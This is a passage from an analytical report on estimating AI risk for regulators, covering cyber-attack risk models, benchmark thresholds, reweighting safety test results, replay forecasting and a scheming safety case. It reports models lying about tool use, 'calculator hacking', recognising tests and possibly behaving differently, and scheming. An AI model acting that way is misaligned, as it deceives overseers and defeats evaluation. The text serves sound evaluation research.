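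P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B).

Here sᵢ means that step i succeeds, and B is the hardest benchmark task the AI model can solve. Each factor in the risk model depends on one of two benchmarks. Murray and colleagues generally used Cybench for steps that require cryptography or inventive use of tools. They used BountyBench, which consists of 40 real vulnerabilities, for steps that exploit software in real use. They had no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so even the phishing scenario relies on these two.

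The human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. Each estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability, with a range and a confidence level for every figure, then repeated the estimates after a discussion. Because this process takes weeks or months, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios, playing five different experts, and one human expert checked its figures.

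On the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the language model's. A regulator who relied on the eight simulated panels might therefore badly underestimate the risk, or might avoid an exaggeration by the human experts, and no data exist to show which.

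With the AI systems of late 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two. Murray and colleagues attribute the falls partly to Claude's ranges, which were often narrower than those in the estimates without AI. The estimates without AI had long tails of high values, so the narrower ranges lowered the average even when Claude estimated little change. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

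### Average harm or the probability of exceeding a limit

Murray and colleagues combine the estimates by fitting a distribution to each expert's answers and drawing many random samples, taking all the factors in a sample from the same expert. This produces a distribution of annual harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) hope such distributions will support statements like "we can be 90% confident" that annual damage from a model with a given score will exceed $1 billion.

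A limit on expected harm and a limit on the probability of large harm can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose eight of nine equally weighted experts are sure that a model would add $200 million of harm a year, and the ninth is sure that it would add $10 billion. The average is about $1.3 billion, so a regulator with a $1 billion limit on expected harm would act because of one expert. The probability of exceeding $1 billion is only one in nine, or 11%, so a regulator who acts only when that probability is above 20%, as in the earlier illustration, would not act.

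The human estimates for ransomware were lopsided in this way, with an average above the middle half of the distribution. Rare disasters may well account for most of the harm, so such a high average isn't necessarily wrong. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to judge extreme events intuitively. A threshold set in expected harm therefore depends heavily on the part of the distribution that experts estimate worst.

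### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

The nine scenarios are Bayesian networks, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends for setting thresholds. The report criticizes AI companies for using strict yes-or-no cutoffs and undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant".

A Bayesian network consists of nodes joined by arrows. Each node is a variable, such as the quality of the malicious code a model can write, with several possible states. An arrow from one node to another means the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second's states, and a table of conditional probabilities records by how much. When someone enters new evidence at one node, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities at the others.

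Benchmarks and red-team results can inform nodes about the AI model, such as how good its code is or how persuasive its messages are. Records of past incidents can inform nodes about attackers and victims, although Jackson and colleagues warn that security companies may overstate a threat to sell products. Analysts fill the gaps with expert judgement, which they weight as if it were some number of observed cases. For example, suppose experts estimate a 20% success rate and the analyst treats this as worth ten cases, two of them successes. If investigators then record 4 successes in 40 real attempts, the combined estimate is 6 in 50, or 12%. If the analyst had treated the experts' estimate as worth 100 cases, the combined estimate would be 24 in 140, or about 17%.

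The report's case study is phishing. AI can make phishing messages more realistic, tailor them to the victim, automate the infrastructure behind them and increase their number. It can also help defenders block them. An analyst who separates these effects, rather than relying on a single persuasiveness score, can account for a model that writes much better messages but produces few extra victims because filters have improved too.

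### A worked example with three nodes

A small invented network shows how a benchmark result leads to a decision. The first node is whether an AI model has an ability that helps attackers. It has arrows to two other nodes, the benchmark result and whether an attack succeeds.

- The prior probability that the model has the ability is 20%.
- A model with the ability passes the benchmark 90% of the time, and a model without it passes 30% of the time.
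- Attacks succeed 10% of the time if the model has the ability and 2% of the time otherwise.

Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year and each success does $1 million of damage. A model with the ability then adds 80 successes, or $80 million of harm, and a model without it adds nothing. The regulator's limit on added expected harm is $30 million.

Before the test, the added expected harm is 20% of $80 million, or $16 million. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3, which raises the probability that the model has the ability from 20% to about 43% and the expected harm to about $34 million. A failure lowers the probability to about 3.4% and the expected harm to about $2.8 million. The regulator should therefore impose safeguards only if the model passes.

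The $30 million limit can also be written as a threshold for the likelihood ratio. Added harm exceeds the limit when the probability of the ability is above 30/80, or 37.5%, which is odds of 0.6. The prior odds are 0.25, so added harm exceeds the limit if the likelihood ratio is above 2.4. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 3.

The decision depends as much on the number of attacks, which no benchmark can predict, as on the test. With 500 attacks a year instead of 1,000, the probability that the model has the ability would have to exceed 75% to justify acting. That requires a likelihood ratio above 12, so a pass would no longer be enough. With 2,000 attacks, the threshold falls to about 19%, which is below the prior, so the regulator should act without any test.

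### A common threshold in expected harm

Companies currently set their own cyber thresholds. To illustrate the consequences, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares two models released in April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as High and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold.

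Anterola and colleagues want a minimum that applies to every company, and they use expected harm to put the companies' differently worded thresholds on one scale. For each type of attack, expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the probability of success and the harm per success. They subtract the expected harm without AI, add up the differences across attack types, and multiply the total by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through an API, lower for restricted access, and can be higher if the weights are released.

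For a model at the level of Mythos Preview, they estimate that public access would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. They compare this with the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53, which requires developers to address catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law's figure refers to a single incident and theirs is an annual total made up mostly of small crimes.

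Few of the inputs are measurements:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks completed | 6 of 10 for Mythos Preview | Measured |
| Annual harm from cybercrime without AI | $500 billion | Other researchers' estimate, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Division of that harm among ten types of attack | Adds up to $500 billion | Assumed, and fitted to the total |
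| Extra attempts and successes due to AI | $67.9 billion of added harm | Assumed, with the simulation as partial evidence |
| Exposure under restricted access | Differs by type of release | Assumed, without a source |

Anterola and colleagues call the assumed values illustrative priors and want them replaced with expert estimates, incident data and audits. They haven't yet run the simulations that would carry the uncertainty through to the total, so $67.9 billion is a single figure without a range.

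### The proposed minimum for cyber capability

The minimum threshold they propose is a capability threshold. A developer must add safeguards if its model completes the full simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using a fixed setup and 100 million tokens per attempt. Higher thresholds would cover models that find vulnerabilities on their own and models that break into hardened targets from start to finish. These higher thresholds now matter more because GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview have passed the minimum.

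Anterola and colleagues chose the completed attack over Cybench because the best models already solve about 93% of Cybench. This puts current models near the top of the 2025 pilot's scale, the range where the two groups of experts disagreed most.

A model meets the rule if it succeeds at least once in an agreed number of attempts. The rule requires the lower Clopper-Pearson bound on the completion rate to be above zero, which is meant to guard against chance results but adds no protection, because a single success always puts the bound above zero.

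With only ten attempts, the rule would also miss many capable models. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten. To reduce that chance below 5%, the tester would need 59 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts, and Anterola and colleagues list its success rate as below 5%. Ten failures are too few to show this, because the 95% upper bound on the rate is 26%.

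### How far to trust the estimates

Nobody has measured how well calibrated these experts are, because there is no data on how often attackers with a particular AI model succeed. In the larger study, Murray and colleagues could only check whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as they should if they recognized that they might be wrong. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the experts took account of each other's views, not that those views were accurate.

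Multiplying probabilities can enlarge such errors. If an expert overestimates each of ten steps by 20%, the product is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 times too high. If the errors are the same size but random in direction, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.8. One person's errors are likely to lean in the same direction, so the larger figure is a real possibility. Anterola and colleagues took the ransomware study's probabilities for an attack by a skilled criminal group, which give an overall success rate of about 8.4%. Varying just two of the steps within plausible limits produced overall rates between about 5% and 12%.

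The 8.4% is also far below the 60% of simulated attacks that Mythos Preview completed. The figures measure different things, since a simulation with a fixed entry point is easier to repeat than a crime against a company that defends itself. Anterola and colleagues use the simulation for their total and the product only as an illustration. They acknowledge that the simulation doesn't directly estimate how often real attacks succeed. Group B raised a similar objection to Cybench.

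Adding up the losses from separate types of attack can also give the wrong total. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that an attack can spread through connected systems. Passwords stolen in one crime can also be used to commit the next. The total will be too high if an analyst counts the same ransom payment under both password theft and ransomware, or too low if the analyst leaves out the spread to other companies.

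These are good reasons to distrust the totals, but a capability cutoff rests on the same judgements without stating them. In the three-node example, suppose a regulator requires safeguards for any model that passes the benchmark. With the other inputs unchanged, that rule gives the same decisions as the $30 million limit only if there are between about 875 and 10,900 attacks a year. With fewer attacks, even a model that passes needs no safeguards under the limit, and with more, even a model that fails needs them. A regulator who adopts the cutoff without a risk model is making an assumption about the number of attacks that nobody can see or dispute. Murray and colleagues defend publishing their numbers because experts can then identify exactly which figure they dispute.

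The same calculation also favours cutoffs. The rule is right across a twelvefold range in the number of attacks, so the regulator can use it without a precise estimate of that number. This supports the approach of Koessler and colleagues, who would use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds and then decide mainly by capability. Anterola and colleagues say they follow this approach, but also that their lowest threshold would stand even if their harm estimates changed. If so, those estimates can't show that the threshold is in the right place.

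### Which input can reverse the decision

The next table shows a sensitivity calculation, which changes one input at a time to test whether the decision changes. It uses the estimates and the $1 billion reference from Anterola and colleagues. The last column shows how much of the exposure under public access could remain before added harm exceeds $1 billion.

| Change | Added annual harm with public access | Exposure that keeps harm at $1 billion |
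|---|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| Harm without AI is $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| Harm without AI is $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |
| Defensive AI cancels 75% of the added harm from low-skill attacks | $30.7 billion | 3.3% |
| Defensive AI cancels all of it | $18.3 billion | 5.5% |

None of these changes brings the estimated harm from public access below $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues therefore limit their strong claims to public access, but their test of defensive AI is incomplete because it lets defenders cancel the harm that AI adds but not reduce the harm that already exists. The added $67.9 billion is about 14% of the $500 billion baseline. If the same model helped defenders prevent that share of existing cybercrime, its net effect would be zero, and expected harm would no longer justify restricting it. Attackers may adopt AI faster than defenders,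 as Murray and colleagues assume, but nobody has estimated the two effects together.

Loss statistics collected after release probably couldn't confirm or refute the estimate either. Murray and colleagues suggest that a prediction of ten times more damage would be easy to check against yearly figures. But a 14% increase would be very hard to detect when estimates of the baseline range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

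For restricted access, the decision depends mainly on the exposure factor. If safeguards leave 1% of the exposure under public access, the central estimate of added harm is about $0.7 billion, below the reference. If they leave 3%, it is about $2 billion. A modest change in how often criminals pass identity checks, take over legitimate accounts or get round a model's refusals could account for that difference. Anterola and colleagues have no measurements of these rates for any developer. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers have full access to the model in both of their studies that used experts' estimates, so neither covers these rates. A regulator considering restricted release would therefore learn more from an audit of those safeguards than from another cyber benchmark.

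## Estimating harm in real use from results on test prompts

The cyber estimates depended heavily on how often people would attack, which no benchmark measures. Ordinary safety tests have a similar gap, because testers pick prompts that are likely to make a model fail, while most users want help with things like emails or homework. A model may therefore fail far more often in a test than in use. To estimate real-world failures from test results, an evaluator has to compare the mix of prompts in the test (the evaluation distribution) with the mix the model receives in real use (the deployment distribution).

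### Reweighting by prompt type

The simplest method divides prompts into types. Let fₖ be the failure rate on type k in the test, and let qₖ be that type's share of real use. Then

failure rate in real use = Σ qₖ × fₖ.

Here is an invented example with two types:

| Prompt type | Share of test | Failure rate | Share of real use | Failures per million real requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80% | 10% | 1% | 1,000 |
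| Ordinary | 20% | 0.1% | 99% | 990 |

The model's failure rate on the test, where 80% of prompts are adversarial, is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or 8.0%. In real use, where 1% of requests are adversarial, the rate is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or 0.2%, which is about 2,000 failures per million requests. If a regulator permits a failure rate of 0.5%, the model is far over the limit on the raw score but well under it after reweighting. This result depends on the assumed mix of requests. If 5% of real requests were adversarial, the rate would be 0.6%, above the limit.

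Reweighting also makes the estimate depend mostly on the ordinary prompts. Only 200 of the 1,000 test prompts are ordinary, and at a failure rate of 0.1% they will most likely produce no failures. With no failures, the exact upper bound on the failure rate for ordinary prompts is 1.5%, so the rate in real use could be as high as 1.6%. The 800 adversarial prompts do little to narrow this range, because such prompts make up only 1% of real use. Someone who wants to estimate harm in real use should therefore test many more ordinary prompts than someone who is looking for weaknesses.

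### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, state two conditions for this kind of adjustment. The first, overlap, is that every kind of prompt in real use also appears in the test. The second, covariate shift, is that only the mix of prompts differs, so each kind has the same failure rate in both places. (A prevalence shift, by contrast, changes how common the failures themselves are.)

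The second condition fails if attackers try harder than the testers did. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* reports that GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws in a cybersecurity benchmark. When researchers gave it better supporting software, it exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them in several attempts. In the worked example, if real attackers succeeded on 30% of adversarial prompts instead of 10%, the failure rate in real use would double to 0.4% with the same mix of prompts.

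An evaluator can also mistake a fault in the records for a change in the mix of cases. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. When less active customers became more common, reweighting estimated the model's F1 score with an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. But when a simulated data fault recorded zero activity for half the customers, the error was 0.16 for reweighting and 0.09 for assuming no change. Reweighting did worse because it treated the false zeros as a real drop in listening.

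Something similar could happen with AI models. Suppose a developer updates the software that labels requests as adversarial, and the recorded share of adversarial requests rises from 1% to 2% although users are behaving as before. Reweighting would raise the estimated failure rate from 0.2% to 0.3%, even though the real rate had not changed.

### Failure rate, prevalence and severity

A failure rate in real use still treats every failure as equally bad. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, of which 14 gave a principled reason for their levels. They propose estimating

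expected harm = failure rate × prevalence × severity.

The first two factors alone can change the picture. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of prompts about sexual content and 85% of prompts about violence or extremism. Yu and colleagues multiplied the remaining shares by how common each subject is in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Sexual content made up 5.93% of requests there and violence or extremism 0.79%, so the estimated rates of harmful answers were about 1.15% and 0.12% of all requests. (A table in the paper's main text swaps the results for the two subjects, but the appendix has them the right way round.)

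This calculation also needs the covariate shift condition. A language model wrote most of the benchmark's prompts, and they were meant to be harmful, whereas a real request about sex or violence may be innocent. The estimate also omits harmful answers to requests outside these subjects.

Yu and colleagues illustrated the full formula by estimating a small chatbot company's annual liability for copyright infringement. Their estimate includes "discount factors" to account for failures that never lead to the harm being estimated. In this example, the main discount factor is the chance that an infringement ends in a lawsuit.

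| Factor | Value | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on copyright requests that use jailbreaks | 0.6% | Uses a fixed set of known jailbreak templates |
| Share of requests that resemble jailbreaks | About 1% (9,845 of 1,039,785 in WildChat) | Covers jailbreaks on every subject, and misses plain requests for protected text |
| Chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit | 0.2% | Divides US copyright lawsuits by takedown notices, which aren't specific to AI |
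| Requests a year | 3.65 million | Assumes 1,000 daily users who make ten requests each |
| Damages | $31,591 | A typical award, not the average one |

The product is about $13,000 a year, which Yu and colleagues round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. They present the estimate as an illustration, not a prediction.

The last row causes the largest error that can be calculated from Yu and colleagues' own figures. They averaged the awards on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to rare, enormous ones, but expected liability requires the ordinary average. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution with the reported spread, the ordinary average is about $400,000 and the annual liability is about $170,000, some 13 times their figure.

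Discount factors also need to match the harm the regulator cares about. When a model copies an author's work, the author loses something whether or not anyone sues. With the lawsuit factor included, the formula measures the company's costs, which would fall if suing became harder. A regulator concerned with the copying itself should leave that factor out.

The 1% figure for jailbreaks is also uncertain. WildChat's users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to the publication of their conversations. People planning something illegal may have stayed away, and people who enjoy testing chatbots may have been more likely to join. Yu and colleagues counted well-known jailbreak patterns, so their total would miss newer techniques. In the worked example, each additional percentage point of adversarial use adds about 1,000 failures per million requests.

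Prevalence can also mean how many people use a product. Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to US teenagers in mental-health scenarios. For suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT has 59% of this use and Claude 3%. The burden estimates could help a regulator decide which company to inspect first, but they would be a poor basis for calling one model more dangerous than the other.

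### Replaying real conversations before release

A developer with access to real conversations can skip the division into types and sample those conversations directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses. After release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compared the rates.

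The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, which they forecast from conversations with GPT-5.2. Rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
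| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. But the method correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple, which a regulator would want to know before release.

Across three releases, Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, which covers only disallowed content. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the usual test in 7. But for GPT-5.4, replay did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, although it did do better on the rates that changed a lot. The team also improved its method and revised its predictions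 after GPT-5.4 came out, though before looking at the results, so the predictions were not quite forecasts.

Yu and colleagues recommend adding a safety margin when extrapolating from a benchmark to real use, and the forecast errors for GPT-5.4 suggest roughly how large it should be. Of the 20 actual rates, 5 were more than twice the forecast, and only the rate for calculator hacking was more than four times the forecast. If future errors are similar, a behaviour forecast at half the permitted rate has about a 25% chance of exceeding that rate, so a regulator who acts when the chance is above 20%, as in the earlier illustration, should act. If the forecast is a quarter of the permitted rate, the chance is about 5%, and the regulator could hold off. These percentages are rough because they come from one release of one product.

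Williams and colleagues also traced the source of the errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and comparing the result with its real behaviour. The model and the prompts were the same, so any difference came from the test environment. They found that the environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The main problem was therefore that the second condition for reweighting did not hold, because the failure rate differed on the same prompts. A better estimate of the mix would not have solved this. They think the chief cause was a difference in the software used to generate responses, which OpenAI has since fixed.

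Outside auditors can't see ChatGPT's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations instead of private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate of a behaviour 64% of the time, which is better than chance, but a regulator shouldn't clear a model on that basis. The comparison covered only ordinary ChatGPT use and left out business customers, developers using the API, and conversations with attached files.

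### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are too rare for replay to catch reliably. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, since a prompt that the model refuses today might still have a 0.1% chance of producing one. They do this either by sampling many responses or, with less computation, by using the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful text. They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in the test to the riskiest ones in a much larger set.

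Let p(n) be the probability of failure that only 1 prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln(−ln p(n)) rises roughly in a straight line with ln n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p(n) by about the same fraction. They fit this line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

In an invented example, the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts fail at least 0.01% of the time, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 fail at least 0.1% of the time. If p is the failure rate, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9 between these two points, or to 0.75 of its earlier value. If each further tenfold step multiplies it by 0.75 again, it falls to 5.2 and then 3.9. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore fail about 2% of the time, although no test prompt failed nearly that often.

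Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability of failure on any single prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger than that. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability that the model would produce one specified harmful text, which differs from the chance that a user gets useful instructions.

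The method accounts for the larger number of prompts in real use but not for differences in the kinds of prompts, because it assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution. It also assumes that attackers don't learn from their failures. For a developer expecting billions of requests, an estimate that is off by a factor of ten may still be more useful than a test of a thousand prompts that found no harmful responses.

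### Bounding the effect of unrecorded differences

Even a good division into types leaves out things that affect failure, such as who wrote the prompt or what they intended. Lin and colleagues calculate how wrong a reweighted estimate could be because of such omitted variables:

error ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The evaluator can calculate two of these quantities from the data:

- σ is the typical error when the recorded variables are used to predict failures.
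- ν is the typical size of the weights, where a prompt's weight is its share of real use divided by its share of the test.

The other three describe variables that nobody recorded:

- C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in failures that these variables would explain.
- C_D² is the proportion by which including them would raise the average squared weight.
- ρ is the correlation between the two effects, and is 1 in the worst case.

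In the worked example, σ is about 0.27 and ν about 2.2. If C_Y² and C_D² are both just 1% and ρ is 1, the error could be as large as 0.6 percentage points. The failure rate in real use might then be 0.8% instead of 0.2%, above the regulator's 0.5% limit. If C_Y² and C_D² are both 10%, the failure rate could be about 6%.

The bound is so wide partly because it combines failures mostly from adversarial prompts with the large weights of ordinary ones. Applying the bound to each type separately gives a tighter answer. If the 1% figures hold within both types, the worst case is 0.23%. That assumption is stronger but easier to debate, because people can ask what might differ among ordinary users in particular.

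An evaluator cannot learn the three unknown quantities from any amount of test data. Lin and colleagues suggest comparing them with variables that the evaluator did record. For example, the evaluator could leave out the user's language, see how much the estimate changes, and ask whether anything unrecorded is likely to matter more. With some labelled results from real use, the evaluator can also infer how strong the omitted variables must have been.

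### Checking an automated judge on each new model

All these methods require deciding which responses are failures. When there are hundreds of thousands of responses, a language model usually grades them. Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release, so any failures it can't detect are missing from both the forecast and the result. The forecast then looks accurate even though it omits them.

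Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a check. The evaluator first collects a small set of trusted grades and fits a conversion from the judge's scores to those grades. For each new model, the evaluator then gets trusted grades for a few of its responses and calculates

average residual = average of (trusted grade − grade predicted from the judge's score).

If this is close to zero, the conversion still works on average. If not, the evaluator should either refit the conversion or not report an absolute level for that model.

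One experiment tested the method on 4,961 prompts with five language model configurations. A conversion from the judge's scores to trusted grades, fitted on the original configuration, also worked for a near copy, a more expensive model and a model with a different prompt. It failed for a model instructed to be unhelpful, whose trusted grades averaged 0.31 below the predictions. Without any conversion, the 95% confidence intervals from the judge's scores did not contain the correct value in any of 50 runs. GPT-5 supplied the trusted grades, so the results show agreement with a better model, not with human experts.

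Landesberg and Narayan also tried reweighting an older model's responses by how likely the new model would be to write them, which avoids generating new responses. This ranked pairs of models correctly only 38% of the time, and 47% after they stabilized the weights, when guessing would give 50%. Grading fresh responses ranked pairs correctly 94% of the time. The older model had seldom written responses typical of the newer ones, so the overlap condition failed. Replay avoids this problem because the new model writes its own responses.

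The residual check is much weaker for rare failures. Suppose a model fails on 0.2% of requests and the judge catches only half of these failures. A random sample of 1,000 responses would contain one missed failure on average, and none about 37% of the time. To check the judge on rare failures, an evaluator needs a sample with many more of them, such as responses flagged by a second, independent judge.

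### Kinds of use that no test covers

If a kind of use is missing from the test, its weight would be its share of real use divided by zero, so the evaluator can give only a range for the overall failure rate. In the worked example, suppose the test left out a kind of use that makes up 0.5% of real requests. The failure rate on those requests could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate is between 0.2% and 0.7%, and the regulator's limit of 0.5% is inside that range.

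Public benchmarks have large gaps of this type. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions were about the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% were about unreliable performance. None were about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

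Six benchmarks are a small part of what developers now run. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, and their selection includes general-knowledge and common-sense quizzes but no test in which a model acts as an agent. Their result shows that high scores on these six benchmarks, however many questions they contain, provide no direct evidence about loss of control, but it leaves open whether other tests do. The wider review by Yu and colleagues found a related gap: 68% of safety benchmarks use only isolated, single exchanges with the model.

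### When the model recognizes the test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured three signs of it in GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025:

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Alignment tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, asked directly, classifies the conversation as a test | At least 98.9% | 5.4% |
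| The model's written reasoning states that it is being tested | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| The reasoning considers how the model is being overseen | 61.9% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The separate copy was just as good at recognizing ordinary tests of coding and mathematics. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Williams and colleagues note that their results are similar to those reported in 2025 by Needham and colleagues and by Schoen and colleagues.

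A model can recognize a test without behaving differently in it. Automated monitors that read GPT-5.2's reasoning judged that awareness of being tested affected its decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. But a regulator can't tell from those judgments how much the failure rate changed.

Reweighting can't correct for this. Suppose a model fails on 10% of adversarial prompts when it classifies them as real use, and on 1% when it classifies them as tests. It classifies 99% of tests and 5% of real conversations as tests. Its failure rate on adversarial prompts is then 1.1% in testing and 9.6% in real use. Reweighting changes the share of adversarial prompts, but it still multiplies that share by 1.1% instead of 9.6%.

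In principle, the evaluator could treat recognition as another prompt type and give more weight to tests that the model didn't recognize. But only about ten of 1,000 adversarial test prompts would go unrecognized, and those ten would have to represent 95% of real adversarial use. If the model recognized every test, the overlap condition would fail completely. The evaluator also can't be sure which tests the model recognized, because the model may recognize a test without saying so in its reasoning. As with sandbagging, adding more test prompts of the same kind doesn't help, because a safer model that fails on 1% of adversarial prompts in both tests and real use would get almost the same test result.

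A better remedy is to make the test harder to recognize. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with GPT-5.2, all three signs of awareness appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. But most of those conversations don't give a model much opportunity to do serious harm. Tests that do are usually artificial, and models recognize those most easily.

Replaying the work of AI agents could provide more opportunities to observe harm, because agents edit files, run commands and send requests over a network. A developer can't safely let an unreleased model do this on live systems, so another model has to simulate the systems' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave a detector based on GPT-5.4 pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick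 the real one. With a basic simulator, the detector chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. A more capable model might still notice differences that this detector missed.

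## Weighing the evidence in a safety case about scheming

A developer that wants to show a model is safe usually has to combine several test results with assumptions about how the model could cause harm. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power have long written them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the model cannot do X". Evidence, such as a test result, supports the claim, and an argument explains why.

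AI companies have begun to write safety cases too. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case, as well as the ordinary risk assessment, for a model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels.

### What DeepMind claimed

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a paper by Phuong and colleagues. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. They divide the risk into three factors:

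P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme).

DeepMind made an inability argument, which tries to show that the model lacks the abilities it would need. Such an argument doesn't have to establish what goals the model has, which is much harder. It had two parts:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness, meaning the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment, and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans.
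- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

The evidence for the second part came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and the model failed most of them. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which describes its performance as broadly similar to that of the Gemini 2.5 models.

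### How the reviewers weighed the tests

In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published an outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people worked on it about a day a week for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, but they judged it by the standards of a deployment decision.

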